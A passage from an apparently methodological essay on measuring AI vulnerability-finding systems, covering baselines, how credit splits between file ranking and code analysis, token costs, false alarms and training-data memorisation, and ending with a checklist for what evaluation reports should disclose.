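| Cheap open model in a good scaffold | 20 | 1.5 |

Comparison with an unaided expert mainly shows how far the technology has come. The second row is the relevant one for a company that already uses fuzzers. For a decision about restricting a frontier model, the cheap open model is the most relevant baseline, because attackers can already get one. If the baseline finds nothing, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has given people an ability they didn't have.

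The baseline also affects how the credit divides between skills. In the crossed example, suppose the weak ranker put files in random order, and the experimenter replaces it with a ranking by change history. The new ranking finds 7 bugs with the weak analyser and 18 with the strong one. The strong ranker's Shapley share falls from 14 to 7.5, and the analyser's rises from 12 to 15.5. Analysis now gets two-thirds of the credit, even though the strong system hasn't changed.

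### Equal budgets, false alarms and remembered flaws

Equal budgets are hard to arrange because the comparison depends on which tokens are counted. DREA with DeepSeek used about 88,000 paid tokens per function, compared with 442,000 when DeepSeek searched by itself. But DREA's Explorer, which ran on a local machine, processed another 1.3 million tokens. DREA therefore used about a fifth as many paid tokens as DeepSeek alone, but about three times as many tokens in total.

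Giving every system the same number of attempts doesn't make the cost equal. Starace found that, on the easier questions with the simplest scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.44 per correct answer and Opus 4.7 cost $0.24. Sonnet's price per token is lower, but it used more tokens and was right less often.

A model that raises more false alarms can appear better at analysis than it is. In the full DREA system, DeepSeek flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions and GPT-5.2 flagged 53. But DeepSeek also raised more false alarms, flagging 45 of the fixed functions against 28 for GPT-5.2. Sun and Meng then had another model compare the explanation for each correct verdict with the published flaw. DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 had each given the right reason for 36 functions, so DeepSeek's lead of 27 disappeared on this measure.

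An evaluation can guard against this by also testing systems on the fixed code, as Priyanshu and colleagues did, or by limiting every system to the number of reports a reviewer could check. It should also count a find only if the explanation is correct.

Memory is harder to detect. A model that remembers a security advisory may already know both the file and the flaw, and so needs neither skill. Memory adds to the credit for analysis when a separate ranker chooses the code, and can also make the model's ranking look better when the model chooses the code itself. Ji and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using only advisories from November 2025 to April 2026, a period chosen to postdate the models' training. The test becomes less reliable as newer models train on data from that period. Shi and colleagues instead used branches that have no published answer, but getting a program to take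 a chosen branch is only part of finding a vulnerability.

### What a report should disclose

Zhang and colleagues want every published score to come with a description of the scaffold, including how it selects what the model sees, handles tool calls and checks the output. Shi and colleagues also want the task mode and reasoning effort reported. Dahiya and colleagues' main results table shows why such details matter, because it names Claude Code but not the model that ran inside it.

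To divide the credit between triage and analysis, readers also need to know:

- Who or what chose the code. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that an agent steered by its user avoids the problem of localization entirely, so its success says little about how it would do alone.
- What the agent knew about the flaw beforehand, including its type and the mere fact that it existed.
- Who wrote the scaffold's instructions, and whether they had seen the test flaws or others like them.
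- The full cost in money, tokens, time and attempts. This should include failed runs, local models and the hours people spent checking reports.
- The result for every combination of ranker and analyser, with repeated runs and their spread. Shares alone are not enough.
- How many reports were false, how reviewers decided, and how the system did on sound code.
- When each flaw became public, when the model's training data ended, and whether the agent could search the internet.
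- Which functions the agent read.
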